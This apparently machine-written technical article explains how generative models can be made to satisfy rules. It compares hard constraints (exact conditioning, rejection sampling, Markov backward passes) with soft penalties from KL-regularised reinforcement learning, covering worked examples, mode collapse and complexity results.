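# Hard Constraints and Soft Penalties in Steering Generative Models

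## What it means for a generator to obey a rule with certainty

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images, molecules or other objects by drawing them at random from a probability distribution learned from examples. In many uses, the output must follow a rule. For example, the software that reads it may accept only correctly formatted data, or a chemist may want only molecules that contain a certain group of atoms. Developers can steer a model towards such a rule with a soft penalty, which penalizes outputs that break the rule and so makes them rarer, or with a hard constraint, which makes them impossible.

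A language model builds text from tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It works from left to right. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one, appends it, and repeats this until it draws a special token that ends the text. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product (the bar reads "given"):

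P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The generator computes each token's probability from only the tokens already written, which is why ordinary generation takes little compute. Most rules, however, apply to the finished text, including the part not yet written.

The base model is the trained generator before any steering, and a valid output is a complete output that obeys the rule. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) defines a hard constraint as the requirement that an output has positive probability only if it is valid. A soft penalty, however large, still leaves invalid outputs possible. Suppose half of a base model's outputs are invalid and a penalty divides their weight by a thousand. About one output in a thousand is then still invalid, so a service that returns a million outputs a day returns about a thousand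 invalid ones. Training alone has the same limit, because standard fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) never brings the probability of any token to exactly zero, as Kim and colleagues point out, and so never fully removes an output that the base model could produce.

### Three separate guarantees

The claim that a generator "always obeys the rule" can mean different things. For example, an online form might ask for the departure and return days of a trip within a 30-day month, with the rule that the return must come after the departure. A developer who needs realistic test data for the website has a base model that fills each field with a day picked uniformly from 1 to 30, ignoring the rule.

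A program that wrote "depart on the 1st, return on the 2nd" every time would never break the rule and would always finish, but its forms would be useless as test data. Kim and colleagues similarly observe that a text model that can emit only one valid sequence trivially satisfies any hard constraint.

A better program draws the departure day from all 30 days of the month, then draws the return day from the days after it. It never submits an invalid form, but one time in thirty it picks the 30th for departure, which leaves no day for the return, and it submits no form at all. This is a dead end, a partial output that breaks no rule yet but has no valid completion.

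The developer can fix this by removing the 30th from the list of departure days. Every form is then complete and valid, and each of the 29 remaining departure days appears equally often. The base model's valid forms, however, favor earlier departures. There are 435 valid pairs of days, all equally likely, and 29 of them have a departure on the 1st while only one has a departure on the 29th. The 29th should therefore appear once in 435 forms, but it appears once in 29, which is fifteen times too often.

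These programs differ in which of three guarantees they offer. A validity guarantee means that any output the program returns is valid. A completion guarantee means that the program returns a finished, valid output within the limit on length or computing time. A distribution guarantee means that the outputs follow the base model's distribution over valid outputs, either exactly or within a stated error.

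Researchers often treat finishing in time and producing valid output as one property. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), for example, combines them in a single requirement that a good sampler produce a valid sample within a given time. In practice, though, a sampler can obey the rule at every step and never finish. Token masking, which strikes out rule-breaking tokens at each step, can keep opening brackets without ever closing them, as *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) notes. The soundness proof for masking in *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) accordingly covers only outputs that have ended. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in plain English.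 Under a rule that no word may exceed five letters, a model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but it then has almost no sensible way to continue.

All three guarantees apply only to the rule as written. A form for a trip from the 3rd to the 4th is valid even if the customer wanted two weeks.

### The closest valid distribution

The target of the distribution guarantee is the base model's distribution conditioned on the output being valid. Let Z, the constraint mass, be the probability that the unconstrained base model produces a valid output. For the travel form, Z is 435/900, or about 0.48. The conditional distribution gives every invalid output probability zero and every valid output its base probability divided by Z. Valid outputs therefore keep their relative probabilities. If the base model produces one valid text twice as often as another,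 so does the conditional distribution. Kim and colleagues call this distribution the gold model, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls it the filtered model. Exact conditioning means sampling from this distribution rather than from an approximation.

Two measures of the distance between distributions recur in the literature. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p is the average log ratio of an output's probability under q to its probability under p, with outputs drawn from q. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same, it can change if q and p are swapped, and it is infinite if q can produce an output that has zero probability under p. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It runs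 from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outputs in common.

Of all distributions that produce only valid outputs, the conditional distribution is the closest to the base model in KL divergence. Dymetman proves this in a few lines. If q produces only valid outputs, then the base probability of anything q produces equals Z times its conditional probability. Putting that into the definition splits the divergence into two parts:

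KL(q ‖ base) = KL(q ‖ conditional) + log(1/Z)

The second part is the same for every q. The first is zero only when q is the conditional distribution, so the minimum total is log(1/Z). No method that obeys the rule can go below this minimum, and any excess is distortion introduced by the method itself. On the travel form, the minimum is 0.73 nats. The total is 0.98 for the program that strikes out the 30th and 6.80 for the one that always writes the same two dates.

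The KL divergence from the conditional distribution, taken with the model as the first argument, is infinite if the model assigns any probability to invalid outputs, whereas the divergence in the reverse order can be finite. A strong enough penalty can still, in principle, bring the model arbitrarily close to the conditional distribution in total variation.

Staying close to the base model is useful only if it tends to assign higher probability to the better valid outputs. There is some evidence that it does. Parys and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight language model from Meta, translate 1,034 questions into database queries. With the simplest method of exact conditioning on the query grammar, 57.6% of the queries returned the right answer, compared with 52.5% with masking. Both methods produced queries that fit the grammar, so the difference comes from which valid queries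 they produced.

### Exact conditioning one token at a time

A left-to-right generator can sample from the conditional distribution if it knows one extra quantity. The future validity of a partial output is the probability that the base model, continuing from there, ends in a valid output. Write s for the text so far and v for a candidate next token. Bayes' rule gives the correct probability of v, given that the finished text will be valid:

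P(v | s, valid) = P(v | s) × P(valid | s, v) / P(valid | s)

∝ P(v | s) × (future validity of s followed by v)

The second line drops the denominator because it is the same for every candidate v. We therefore multiply each token's base probability by the future validity it leads to, then rescale the products to sum to one.

On the travel form, every departure day has base probability 1/30, and day d has future validity (30 − d)/30. That is 29/30 for the 1st, 1/30 for the 29th and zero for the 30th. A program that weights the days this way is 29 times as likely to pick the 1st as the 29th, which matches the ratio of valid pairs, and it never picks the 30th, which leaves no valid way to complete the form.

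The recipe also gives whole texts the right probability. Each step multiplies the token's base probability by the future validity after the token and divides it by the future validity before it. Over a full text, these ratios cancel except for the last numerator and the first denominator. A finished valid text has future validity 1 and an empty text has future validity Z, so the text's probability is its base probability divided by Z.

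Mathematicians call this reweighting a Doob h-transform, after the probabilist Joseph Doob. Here, the function h is future validity, a term from *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026). Two years earlier, *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had derived the same formula for language models under the name "expected future grammaticality". The formula doesn't require text to be written from left to right. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) applies it to models that start with a fully blanked-out text and fill it in step by step, so the "text so far" can have blanks anywhere.

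Future validity is hard to compute because it is a sum over all the ways the text could continue. In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, Pachet and Roy (2026) prove that such sums are intractable in general, even for a rule as simple as a fixed length. Practical systems therefore approximate future validity or leave it out. Masking in effect sets it to 1 for every token that the rule still allows, and the resulting error can be close to the largest possible. When Nie and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, write strings of balanced brackets under a mask, every output was valid, but they estimated a total variation distance of 0.996 from the conditional distribution.

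### Rejection sampling and its price

Rejection sampling draws from the conditional distribution without computing any future validity. ItRepeatedly draws a complete output from the base model and checks it against the rule, discarding failures until one passes. The method is exact because discarding invalid outputs doesn't change the relative probabilities of the valid ones. If Z is the probability that a draw is valid, a valid output y has probability P(y) of being accepted on the first draw, (1 − Z) × P(y) on the second, and so on. These probabilities sum to P(y)/Z, the conditional probability of y.

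The number of draws is random, with an average of 1/Z. Lipkin and colleagues describe rejection sampling as a Las Vegas algorithm, meaning that its answer is always correct but its running time is random. They add that the average running time is exponential in the KL divergence between target and base. They state this for the choice of a single token, but the algebra is the same for whole outputs, where the KL divergence is −log Z and its exponential is 1/Z. Each additional nat of divergence multiplies the average number of draws by about 2.7.

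Suppose Z is 0.01. The conditional distribution is then 4.6 nats from the base model, and a valid output takes 100 draws on average, but it can take many more. The chance that the first 100 draws all fail is 37%, and the chance that 300 draws all fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. It takes about 1,375 draws to reduce the chance that every draw fails to below one in a million, and no finite number reduces it to zero.

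Any real system stops at some point, and a cap on attempts removes the guarantee of completion. Özgü, Wu and colleagues write in *The Parser Already Knows* that rejection sampling within a fixed budget provides no formal guarantee of compliance. This is true if compliance includes returning an output. A capped sampler that reports failure when it reaches the cap still never returns an invalid output. If the cap counts draws, the outputs it returns also follow the conditional distribution exactly. If the cap counts seconds or tokens, long outputs are more likely than short ones to reach the limit, so the sample shifts towards short outputs without raising an error.

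In practice, Z varies by orders of magnitude between tasks. In the database-query experiment, rejection sampling needed about two draws per query. Parys and colleagues needed 793 draws on average to collect 100 different valid molecules of a prescribed chemical class. When they asked for XML files with certain declarations and left the grammar out of the prompt, 2,000 draws yielded fewer than 100 valid files. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for test scripts for the SQLite database engine and found 2 valid scripts among 500. That suggests 250 draws per valid script, but with only two successes, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 2,000. For the bracket strings, Nie and colleagues put Z near one in ten million.

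Some of these rejected draws can be avoided without giving up exactness. The sampler of Parys and colleagues records every beginning it has found to have no valid completion, and subtracts the probability of those beginnings from later draws. Since this removes only outputs that the check would have rejected anyway, the relative probabilities of valid outputs don't change. With this record, the molecules took 183 draws instead of 793, and the XML files took 440. The record helps little when invalid outputs share few beginnings. If a rule requires a particular token in position 20, a draw can fail only after 19 free choices, so each failure rules out a tiny share of the possible invalid outputs.

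A more drastic way to reduce failed draws is to sample from a different model, one that a prompt or further training has already pushed towards the rule. The check still stops every invalid output, but the valid outputs now follow the substitute model's distribution instead of the base model's. Kim and colleagues, who propose this method, prove that the KL divergence from the base model's conditional distribution to the substitute model is the sum of the distortion that remains after checking and the negative log of the substitute's acceptance rate. A substitute close to that conditional distribution therefore has both a high acceptance rate and little distortion. A high acceptance rate alone doesn't show that the distortion is small, because a substitute that repeats one valid answer also passes the check every time.

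## Training with a penalty for invalid outputs

Developers usually build a soft penalty into a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes outputs, a checker scores each one, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Many models learn to write programs and mathematical proofs this way, with outputs scored 1 if they pass the check and 0 if they fail. The same pass/fail score works for any rule a program can check.

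On its own, this score leaves a lot open. Every model that produces only valid outputs earns the maximum average of 1, including a model that repeats one valid output forever. Developers therefore often add a charge for moving away from the base model. Write v(y) = 1 if the output y is valid and 0 if it isn't. Training then looks for the distribution q that maximizes

J(q) = (average of v under q) − β × KL(q ‖ base)

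The number β sets the relative weight of the two terms. A large β keeps the model close to the base model, even if many of its outputs are invalid. Reducing β gives the penalty for invalid outputs more weight.

### The optimum and the share of valid outputs

Suppose first that training could reach any distribution at all. Define the tilted distribution as the base model reweighted by the exponential of the score:

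p(y) = base(y) × exp(v(y)/β) / N

Here N is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting p into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ base) − (average of v under q)/β + log N

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives J(q) = β log N − β × KL(q ‖ p). The first term doesn't depend on q, so J is highest when KL(q ‖ p) is zero, which happens when q is the tilted distribution.

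With a pass/fail score, tilting multiplies the weight of every valid output by exp(1/β) and leaves invalid outputs alone. If the base model is valid with probability Z, the share of valid outputs μ becomes

μ = Z exp(1/β) / (1 − Z + Z exp(1/β))

Solving for β gives

1/β = log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − Z)/Z)

For example, suppose 1% of the base model's outputs are valid and a developer wants 99.9%. The odds of a valid output have to rise from 1:99 to 999:1, a factor of about 98,900, whose natural logarithm is 11.5. So 1/β must be about 11.5, and β about 0.087. A million outputs would still contain about 1,000 violations. Each further tenfold reduction in violations adds about 2.3 to 1/β, so reaching one violation per million outputs requires a 1/β of about 18.4. No finite value of 1/β eliminates violations entirely.

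The same β can have very different effects on different tasks. At 1/β = 11.5, only about 1% of the bracket strings in Nie and colleagues' task would be valid, because the constraint mass there is near one in ten million. Dymetman therefore suggests that developers specify the target share μ and calculate β from it, which requires an estimate of Z.

Tilting multiplies the probabilities of all valid outputs by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same. The tilted distribution is therefore a mixture of the conditional distribution, with weight μ, and a distribution over invalid outputs, with weight 1 − μ. Its total variation distance from the conditional distribution is 1 − μ, or 0.001 in the example. A program that discarded the invalid outputs would sample exactly from the conditional distribution, using an average of 1.001 draws per valid output.

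As β approaches zero, so does this distance. Dymetman proves that the forward KL, KL(conditional ‖ tilted), which equals −log μ, also goes to zero. The reverse KL, KL(tilted ‖ conditional), is infinite at every β because the tilted distribution still gives invalid outputs some probability.

The difference matters because the usual objective minimizes the reverse KL divergence of the model from its target. A fine-tuned language model never gives any token zero probability, so its reverse KL from the conditional distribution is always infinite. This is true whether the model breaks the rule half the time or once in a billion outputs, so training has no direction in which to improve. Lowering β doesn't solve this, because each value of β makes the target another tilted distribution, never the conditional distribution itself.

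### How a strong penalty can collapse the model

A real model can't reach every distribution. Its architecture rules some out, and training may not find the best of the rest. Dymetman argues that under these limits, a small β pushes the model towards a handful of valid outputs instead of towards the conditional distribution. His argument compares two candidate models, A and B, with valid shares μ(A) and μ(B). From the definition of J,

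J(B) − J(A) = μ(B) − μ(A) − β × [KL(B ‖ base) − KL(A ‖ base)]

As β shrinks, the last term gets smaller, and the candidate with the higher validity scores better even if it is much further from the base model.

He illustrates this with five possible outputs, of which the first three are valid. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, so the conditional distribution on the valid ones is 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Candidate A follows the conditional distribution 93% of the time and produces invalid outputs the other 7%, so its total variation distance from that distribution is 0.07. Candidate B produces the third output 88% of the time and each of the other valid ones 5% of the time. It is 98% valid, but its distance is 0.54. By the formula above, B scores higher than A once 1/β exceeds about 15.6. At that penalty strength, the tilted distribution would produce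 an invalid output only about once in six million. A developer who asked for 99.9% validity would need a much weaker penalty, and so would not trigger this particular reversal.

Training can easily find models like B, because memorizing one valid text only requires raising the probability of one token at each position. Matching the conditional distribution is harder, because the model must estimate future validity correctly at every point where the text could branch. Dymetman presents collapse as a qualitative prediction from these facts, not as a theorem.

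He tests the prediction on a model small enough to compute exactly. It generates sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. The base model's output is valid about 35% of the time. The trained model chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first token when it chooses the third. It can still produce valid sequences by repeating one token. At 1/β = 5, it puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that do this. At 1/β = 10, it puts 97% on the single sequence 000. The total variation distance from the conditional distribution settles near 0.67, although a model of the same kind can reach 0.37. Eight randomly generated base models give the same pattern.

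In this experiment, the closest model, as measured by forward KL, produced valid outputs only 39% of the time, barely more often than the base model. A model that can't retain the first token has to give up either validity or variety.

The last step of the collapse, from three sequences to one, has a different cause. A mixture of the three copying sequences has a higher J than 000 alone, because it is just as valid and closer to the base model, but the training procedure failed to find it. Dymetman reports a similar failure with a model that can remember both earlier tokens and so could match the conditional distribution. Training with a large 1/β still collapsed, but starting from a model already trained at a moderate 1/β greatly reduced the collapse.

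*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a task with graded rewards on which the base model gives the best response at least one time in six. It proves that ordinary policy-gradient training, which follows the slope of the average reward, first drives the probability of that response to almost zero while the average reward rises. The number of steps needed to recover grows exponentially as the permitted shortfall in reward shrinks. A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent this. The construction needs graded rewards, because under a pass/fail reward the average reward is the probability of a best response, so one can't fall while the other rises.

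Their remedy is to train in rounds, measuring each round's KL penalty from the latest model instead of the original one. If every round reached its optimum, the final model would be the tilted distribution for the sum of the rounds' 1/β values. A developer who needed a total of 11.5 could reach it in twelve rounds, each with 1/β slightly below 1. Huang and colleagues prove that small errors in each round don't ruin the result. For most prompts, every intermediate model still gives a best response at least half as often as the base model does.

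*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the average-reward term, whose effect the KL term counteracts but does not remove. It proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by the outcome's current probability, so that outcomes end up with probabilities proportional to their rewards. Under a pass/fail reward, this would make all valid outcomes equally likely. That prevents collapse, but it doesn't reproduce the base model's conditional distribution over valid outcomes unless the base model assigns them equal probability.

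### Training on the conditional distribution directly

The forward KL from the conditional distribution to a language model is normally finite, so training can minimize it. It penalizes a model heavily for neglecting valid outputs and more lightly for producing invalid ones. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses a family of divergences indexed by α, from the forward KL at α = 0 to the reverse KL at α = 1. For any α below 1, the divergence stays finite even when the model produces invalid outputs.

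In their method, an invalid output earns −1 and a valid output earns

(conditional probability / current probability)^(1 − α) − 1

with a cap of 10. At α = 0.25, a valid output that the model produces at a tenth of its target rate earns about 4.6, so training brings it back. At α = 0.999, nearly every valid output earns close to 0, and the method becomes ordinary pass/fail training. The conditional probability depends on Z, which the method estimates for each problem from just four sampled outputs. An estimate from 128 samples gave no clear improvement.

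Kruszewski and colleagues tested this on proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, and used about 10,000 problems, holding out 200 for testing. For each test problem, the model wrote 256 proofs. They compared their method with GRPO, a widely used algorithm for pass/fail training, with and without a KL penalty.

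| Training | Share of proofs that are valid | Problems with at least one valid proof in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

GRPO without a penalty made the average proof more likely to be valid but lost eleven problems that the starting model could solve. On one problem, all sixteen of its attempts were the same proof. Setting α = 0.25 improved both measures, but it solved only four more of the 200 test problems than the starting model and three more than GRPO with a KL penalty. These gains are smaller than the loss under unpenalized GRPO. All of these results come from one model and one task.

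None of the trained models comes close to guaranteeing valid proofs, and even the most accurate one produced invalid proofs more than a quarter of the time. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their method keeps outputs varied but that fewer of them pass the checker. They see little harm in this for theorem proving, but more cause for concern if developers use the method to make a model follow a behavior policy.

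### Why training alone is not enough in general

Token masking can set probabilities to exactly zero, which fine-tuning can't, but masking doesn't guarantee that a model can match the conditional distribution. Kim and colleagues prove that if P ≠ NP, then for some quick left-to-right base model and some quickly checkable rule, no quick left-to-right model can match the base model's distribution conditioned on the rule. "Quick" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. P ≠ NP is the widely believed conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but no quick way to find them.

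The proof supposes that the base model writes a logic puzzle and then a guess of true or false for each of its variables. The rule is that the guess must solve the puzzle, which a program can check quickly. The conditional distribution contains only solvable puzzles, each followed by a solution. A left-to-right model with that distribution would give a puzzle positive probability exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Computing the probability that the model gives to a puzzle's text would therefore be a quick test of whether the puzzle is solvable. For the class of puzzles called 3SAT, no quick test exists if P ≠ NP.

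The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular everyday rule lacks an exact left-to-right model, and it doesn't rule out close approximations. Some rules are easy, such as requiring the text to begin with certain words, because the model can start from those words and continue as usual. Kim and colleagues doubt that an exact left-to-right model exists even for a rule that requires or forbids a single word, but they don't prove that none does.

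### Training first and rejecting afterwards

Their remedy, GUARD, trains a substitute model and then rejects its invalid outputs. Training starts by prompting the base model to follow the rule and fine-tuning on the outputs that pass. It then reduces the forward KL from the conditional distribution, which is the α = 0 case of the method above. This divergence is the sum of the remaining distortion and log(1/acceptance rate), so lowering it limits both the distortion and the rejection rate.

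In the first experiment, Gemma-2B, an open-weight model from Google, generated 30-token texts that had to contain the string "amazing". The base model did so with probability 0.0023, or once in 435 draws. After training on 800,000 sampled texts, the acceptance rate was 0.416, or once in 2.4 draws, and the returned texts were 0.633 nats from the conditional distribution. Training reduced the forward KL from the conditional distribution to the model from 6.07 to 1.51 nats. Ignoring the computation for the updates themselves, the draws saved offset the 800,000 training samples after about 1,850 returned texts.

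Kim and colleagues describe the remaining distortion as minimal. A divergence of 0.633 nats doesn't establish this by itself, since Pinsker's inequality only limits the total variation distance to 0.56. Their other measurements are more reassuring. The word "amazing" appeared throughout the texts, as it does under exact conditioning, and different texts shared few phrases. When they used only a prompt before rejection, the word clustered near the beginning and the texts resembled each other more. They also tried a sampler that forces "amazing" as the last token if it hasn't yet appeared. This sampler always includes the word and discards no texts, but it is 6.06 nats from the conditional distribution.

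In the second experiment, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on short everyday stories received two gloomy opening sentences and had to finish with a happy one, which meant a score above 0.98 from a sentiment classifier. Training raised the acceptance rate from 0.005 to 0.306, so the average number of draws needed fell from 200 to 3.3. Kim and colleagues report that the trained model came closer to the conditional distribution than prompting did, but they plot the divergence without stating its value. A measure of shared word pairs between stories was 0.753 for the trained model, 0.744 for exact conditioning and 0.827 for prompting. The guarantee covers only the classifier's score, so a story can pass with an ending that doesn't fit, such as "Best of luck! Ever!" in one about an uncle who can't afford health care.

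### When a penalty is the better tool

The threshold of 0.98 is arbitrary. It accepts a story that scores 0.981 and rejects one that scores 0.979, although no reader could tell them apart. When outputs can satisfy a rule to varying degrees, a developer can use the score itself as the reward, and the optimum is again the base model reweighted by exp(score/β). Dymetman shows that this distribution is closer to the base model than any other with the same average score. Pushing β towards zero would condition the model on the highest attainable score, which might leave only a few odd outputs, so the developer usually wants a moderate β.

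A trained penalty also adds no computation when the model is in use, because the model generates each output once, with no checker and no discarded drafts. The Gemma model from the first experiment could run this way at the same speed as the base model, though about 58% of its texts would lack the required word. The program could also show the user each word as the model generates it. With whole-output rejection, the program has to hold back the entire text until it passes the check.

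## Fixing the length of a sequence: where exact conditioning is cheap and where it is intractable

A lyricist may need a line of exactly eight words, and a display may have room for exactly 20 tokens. In both cases the output must end at position L, which a program can check by counting. The computation needed to condition exactly on this rule depends on the generator. If each symbol depends only on the one before it, the computation grows in proportion to L. For language models in general, no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

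### The backward pass on a Markov chain

A Markov chain generates each next symbol with probabilities that depend only on the current symbol. Future validity therefore depends only on the current symbol and the number of symbols still to come, so a small table can hold every value.

Write h(t, s) for the future validity of symbol s at position t. The program fills in the table from the end. At the last position, h(L, s) is 1 if the rule allows s there and 0 if it doesn't. Each earlier entry is an average over the possible next symbols s′:

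h(t, s) = Σ P(s′ | s) × h(t + 1, s′)

Any symbol that the rule forbids at its position gets the value zero. To fix the length at L, the rule allows only the end marker at position L and forbids it at every earlier position. Once the table is full, the program generates from left to right, choosing each next symbol with probability P(s′ | s) × h(t + 1, s′) / h(t, s).

For example, suppose a chain starts at A. From A it stays at A with probability 0.9 and moves to B with probability 0.1, and from B it goes to each symbol with probability 0.5. The third symbol must be B. At position 3, future validity is 0 for A and 1 for B. At position 2, it is the chance of going to B next, which is 0.1 from A and 0.5 from B. At position 1, it is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14, which is the constraint mass Z.

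The two valid sequences are AAB, with probability 0.09, and ABB, with probability 0.05. The second symbol should therefore be A with probability 0.09/0.14, or 64%. A sampler that checks only whether B is still reachable would choose A 90% of the time, because B is reachable from both symbols.

With n symbols and sequences of length L, the table has L × n entries, each a sum of n terms, so filling it takes about L × n² steps. The program fills the table once, and generating each sequence then takes about L × n steps. For 50 symbols and a length of 100, filling the table takes about 250,000 multiplications and accounts for all 50¹⁰⁰ possible sequences.

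Pachet, Roy and Barbieri (2011) used this method to generate music in *Finite-Length Markov Processes with Constraints*. In their example, a chain learned from two short melodies must produce four notes ending on D. The chain can produce 60 four-note melodies, of which 16 end on D, and Z is 77/384, or about 0.20. Their program first deletes choices that can't lead to a valid melody, such as D as the third note, because D never follows D in this chain.

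The deletions alone guarantee that every melody is complete and valid. But if the program then only rescales the remaining probabilities at each step, the melody CCCD becomes 2.67 times as likely as CDCD, although the original chain makes it twice as likely. The backward pass restores the factor of two. The distortion in this example is small, with a total variation distance of about 0.05.

The method is fast enough for live performance. Pachet and colleagues built an instrument called Virtuoso that improvises bebop lines. The player picks target notes in advance with a gesture controller, and the program generates a line that reaches them. In one demonstration, they fixed the first, middle and last notes of a 43-note phrase by the jazz guitarist John McLaughlin. The program generated each new melody through those three notes in less than a millisecond.

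### Rules and models with longer memories

Checking some rules requires a separate record of the sequence so far. A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and accepts or rejects it. It is deterministic if the current state and the next symbol allow only one next state. For example, an automaton that accepts only lines of 36 syllables can use the number of syllables so far as its state.

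*Exact Sampling for Regular and Markov Constraints With Belief Propagation* (Papadopoulos, Pachet and colleagues, 2015) runs the backward pass on pairs of a chain symbol and an automaton state. Each pair contains everything that affects the next-symbol probabilities and whether the automaton accepts the sequence, so the sampling stays exact. With q automaton states, the time is at most proportional to L × (n × q)². Each second, the paper's program produced about 1,100 lines of 36 syllables, compared with 230 for a constraint solver.

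They also generated eight-word sequences in the style of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*, with a limit on how many consecutive words the program could copy from the original. A random walk through the automaton produced many sequences too often or too rarely. With the backward pass, the frequencies closely matched the estimated probabilities. The exact method produced 3,500 sequences per second, about a third fewer than the random walk's 5,500.

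A chain can also remember its last K symbols. It is then equivalent to an ordinary chain whose states are K-symbol fragments, but there can be n^K of these. Some music generators therefore store only the fragments that occur in their training pieces and predict from the longest one that matches the preceding symbols. *Exact Regular-Constrained Variable-Order Markov Generation via Sparse Context-State Belief Propagation* (Pachet, 2026) extends exact sampling to these models by using the stored fragments as the states of the table.

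He uses a small example to show what happens if the table keeps less context than the model. In the training data, the symbols 0, 1 are followed by 2 ten times and by 3 eleven times. The rule requires the symbol after the 2 or 3 to be 4. After 1, 2, the next symbol is always 4, but after 1, 3, it is 4 only once in eleven. The correct weights are 10/21 for choosing 2 and 11/21 × 1/11 = 1/21 for choosing 3, so the sampler should choose 3 about 9% of the time.

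The rest of the training data contains a thousand copies each of 6, 2, 5 and 6, 3, 4. A table that records only the last symbol mixes these with the relevant cases, and so estimates future validity at about 0.01 after 2 and 0.99 after 3. A sampler that relies on this table chooses 3 about 99% of the time. A sampler that ignored future validity would choose it 52% of the time, which is much closer to the right answer. All three samplers return only valid sequences, so checking the outputs against the rule would not detect the error.

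### A length rule that counts solutions

In a modern language model, every earlier token can affect the next one, so the state is in effect the whole text. Two texts that end in the same words can continue differently, so a table can't merge them into one entry. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2022) describes the possible continuations as a tree with V^k branches, where V is the vocabulary size and k is the number of tokens still to come. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and five remaining tokens, that is about 3 × 10²³ branches.

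This shows only that the Markov shortcut fails. Pachet and Roy also prove that other shortcuts must fail, unless some famously difficult problems are easy. Their results use two classes of problem, NP-hard and #P-hard. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. It is #P-hard if it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any such problem. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because a count above zero means that one exists.

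Their proof starts with a logical formula in m true/false variables and builds a generator from it:

1. The generator writes m digits by tossing a fair coin for each, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. It checks whether these values satisfy the formula. If they do, it writes the end marker at position m + 1.
3. If they don't, it writes one of two filler symbols with equal probability and puts the end marker at position m + 2.

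Every next-token probability is quick to compute, because checking one set of values is quick. Now impose the rule that the output must end at position m + 1. The valid outputs are exactly the solutions of the formula, and each has probability 1/2^m. The constraint mass is therefore

Z = (number of solutions) / 2^m

The formula "(x or y) and z", for example, has three solutions among its eight possible assignments, so Z is 3/8. Two of the four remaining assignments are solutions if the first digit makes x true, but only one is if it makes x false, so an exact sampler should make x true with probability 2/3. Listing every assignment is easy with three variables, but 100 variables have about 10³⁰ assignments. Any quick, general way to compute Z would also count solutions quickly, so computing Z is #P-hard.

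An exact sampler doesn't have to compute Z, and rejection sampling never does. But if a left-to-right sampler can compute the exact conditional probability of each token it chooses, then dividing any output's probability under the base model by its probability under the sampler gives Z. Even a sampler that ignored probabilities and returned some valid output whenever one existed would solve the formula, which is NP-hard. Rejection sampling avoids neither difficulty, and needs about 10³⁰ draws on average when a formula with 100 variables has one solution.

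Finding the single most probable output is also NP-hard, even without any rule on the output. The proof uses the same generator. Each solution appears in one output, with probability 1/2^m. Each failed assignment splits its probability between the two filler symbols, so each of its outputs has probability 1/2^(m+1). If the formula has a solution, the most probable output therefore contains one. With the length rule, the search is still NP-hard, because a valid output has positive probability only if the formula has a solution.

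In *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) found difficulties in an actual neural architecture similar to those in the generator built around a logic puzzle. They studied single-layer recurrent networks, an older and simpler kind of language model. Whether such a network gives any string a probability above a chosen threshold is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly for every network. If the network's probabilities sum to one and the string's length has a suitable limit, the problem becomes decidable but NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no fast general method can even get arbitrarily close to the highest probability. Their proofs cover the search for the most probable string, not the computation of Z.

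### When the rule is the difficult part

Conditioning can be hard even when the generator has no memory. Nie and colleagues consider a generator that draws every token independently and uniformly, under a rule given by a context-free grammar. These grammars build strings by nesting phrases inside other phrases, as programming languages do. For strings of length n, the future validity of a first token is the number of valid strings that begin with it, divided by the number of ways to fill the other n − 1 positions. Multiplying each first token's future validity by that number of ways, then adding the results, gives the total number of valid strings. Counting valid strings is #P-hard for context-free grammars in general, so computing future validity is too.

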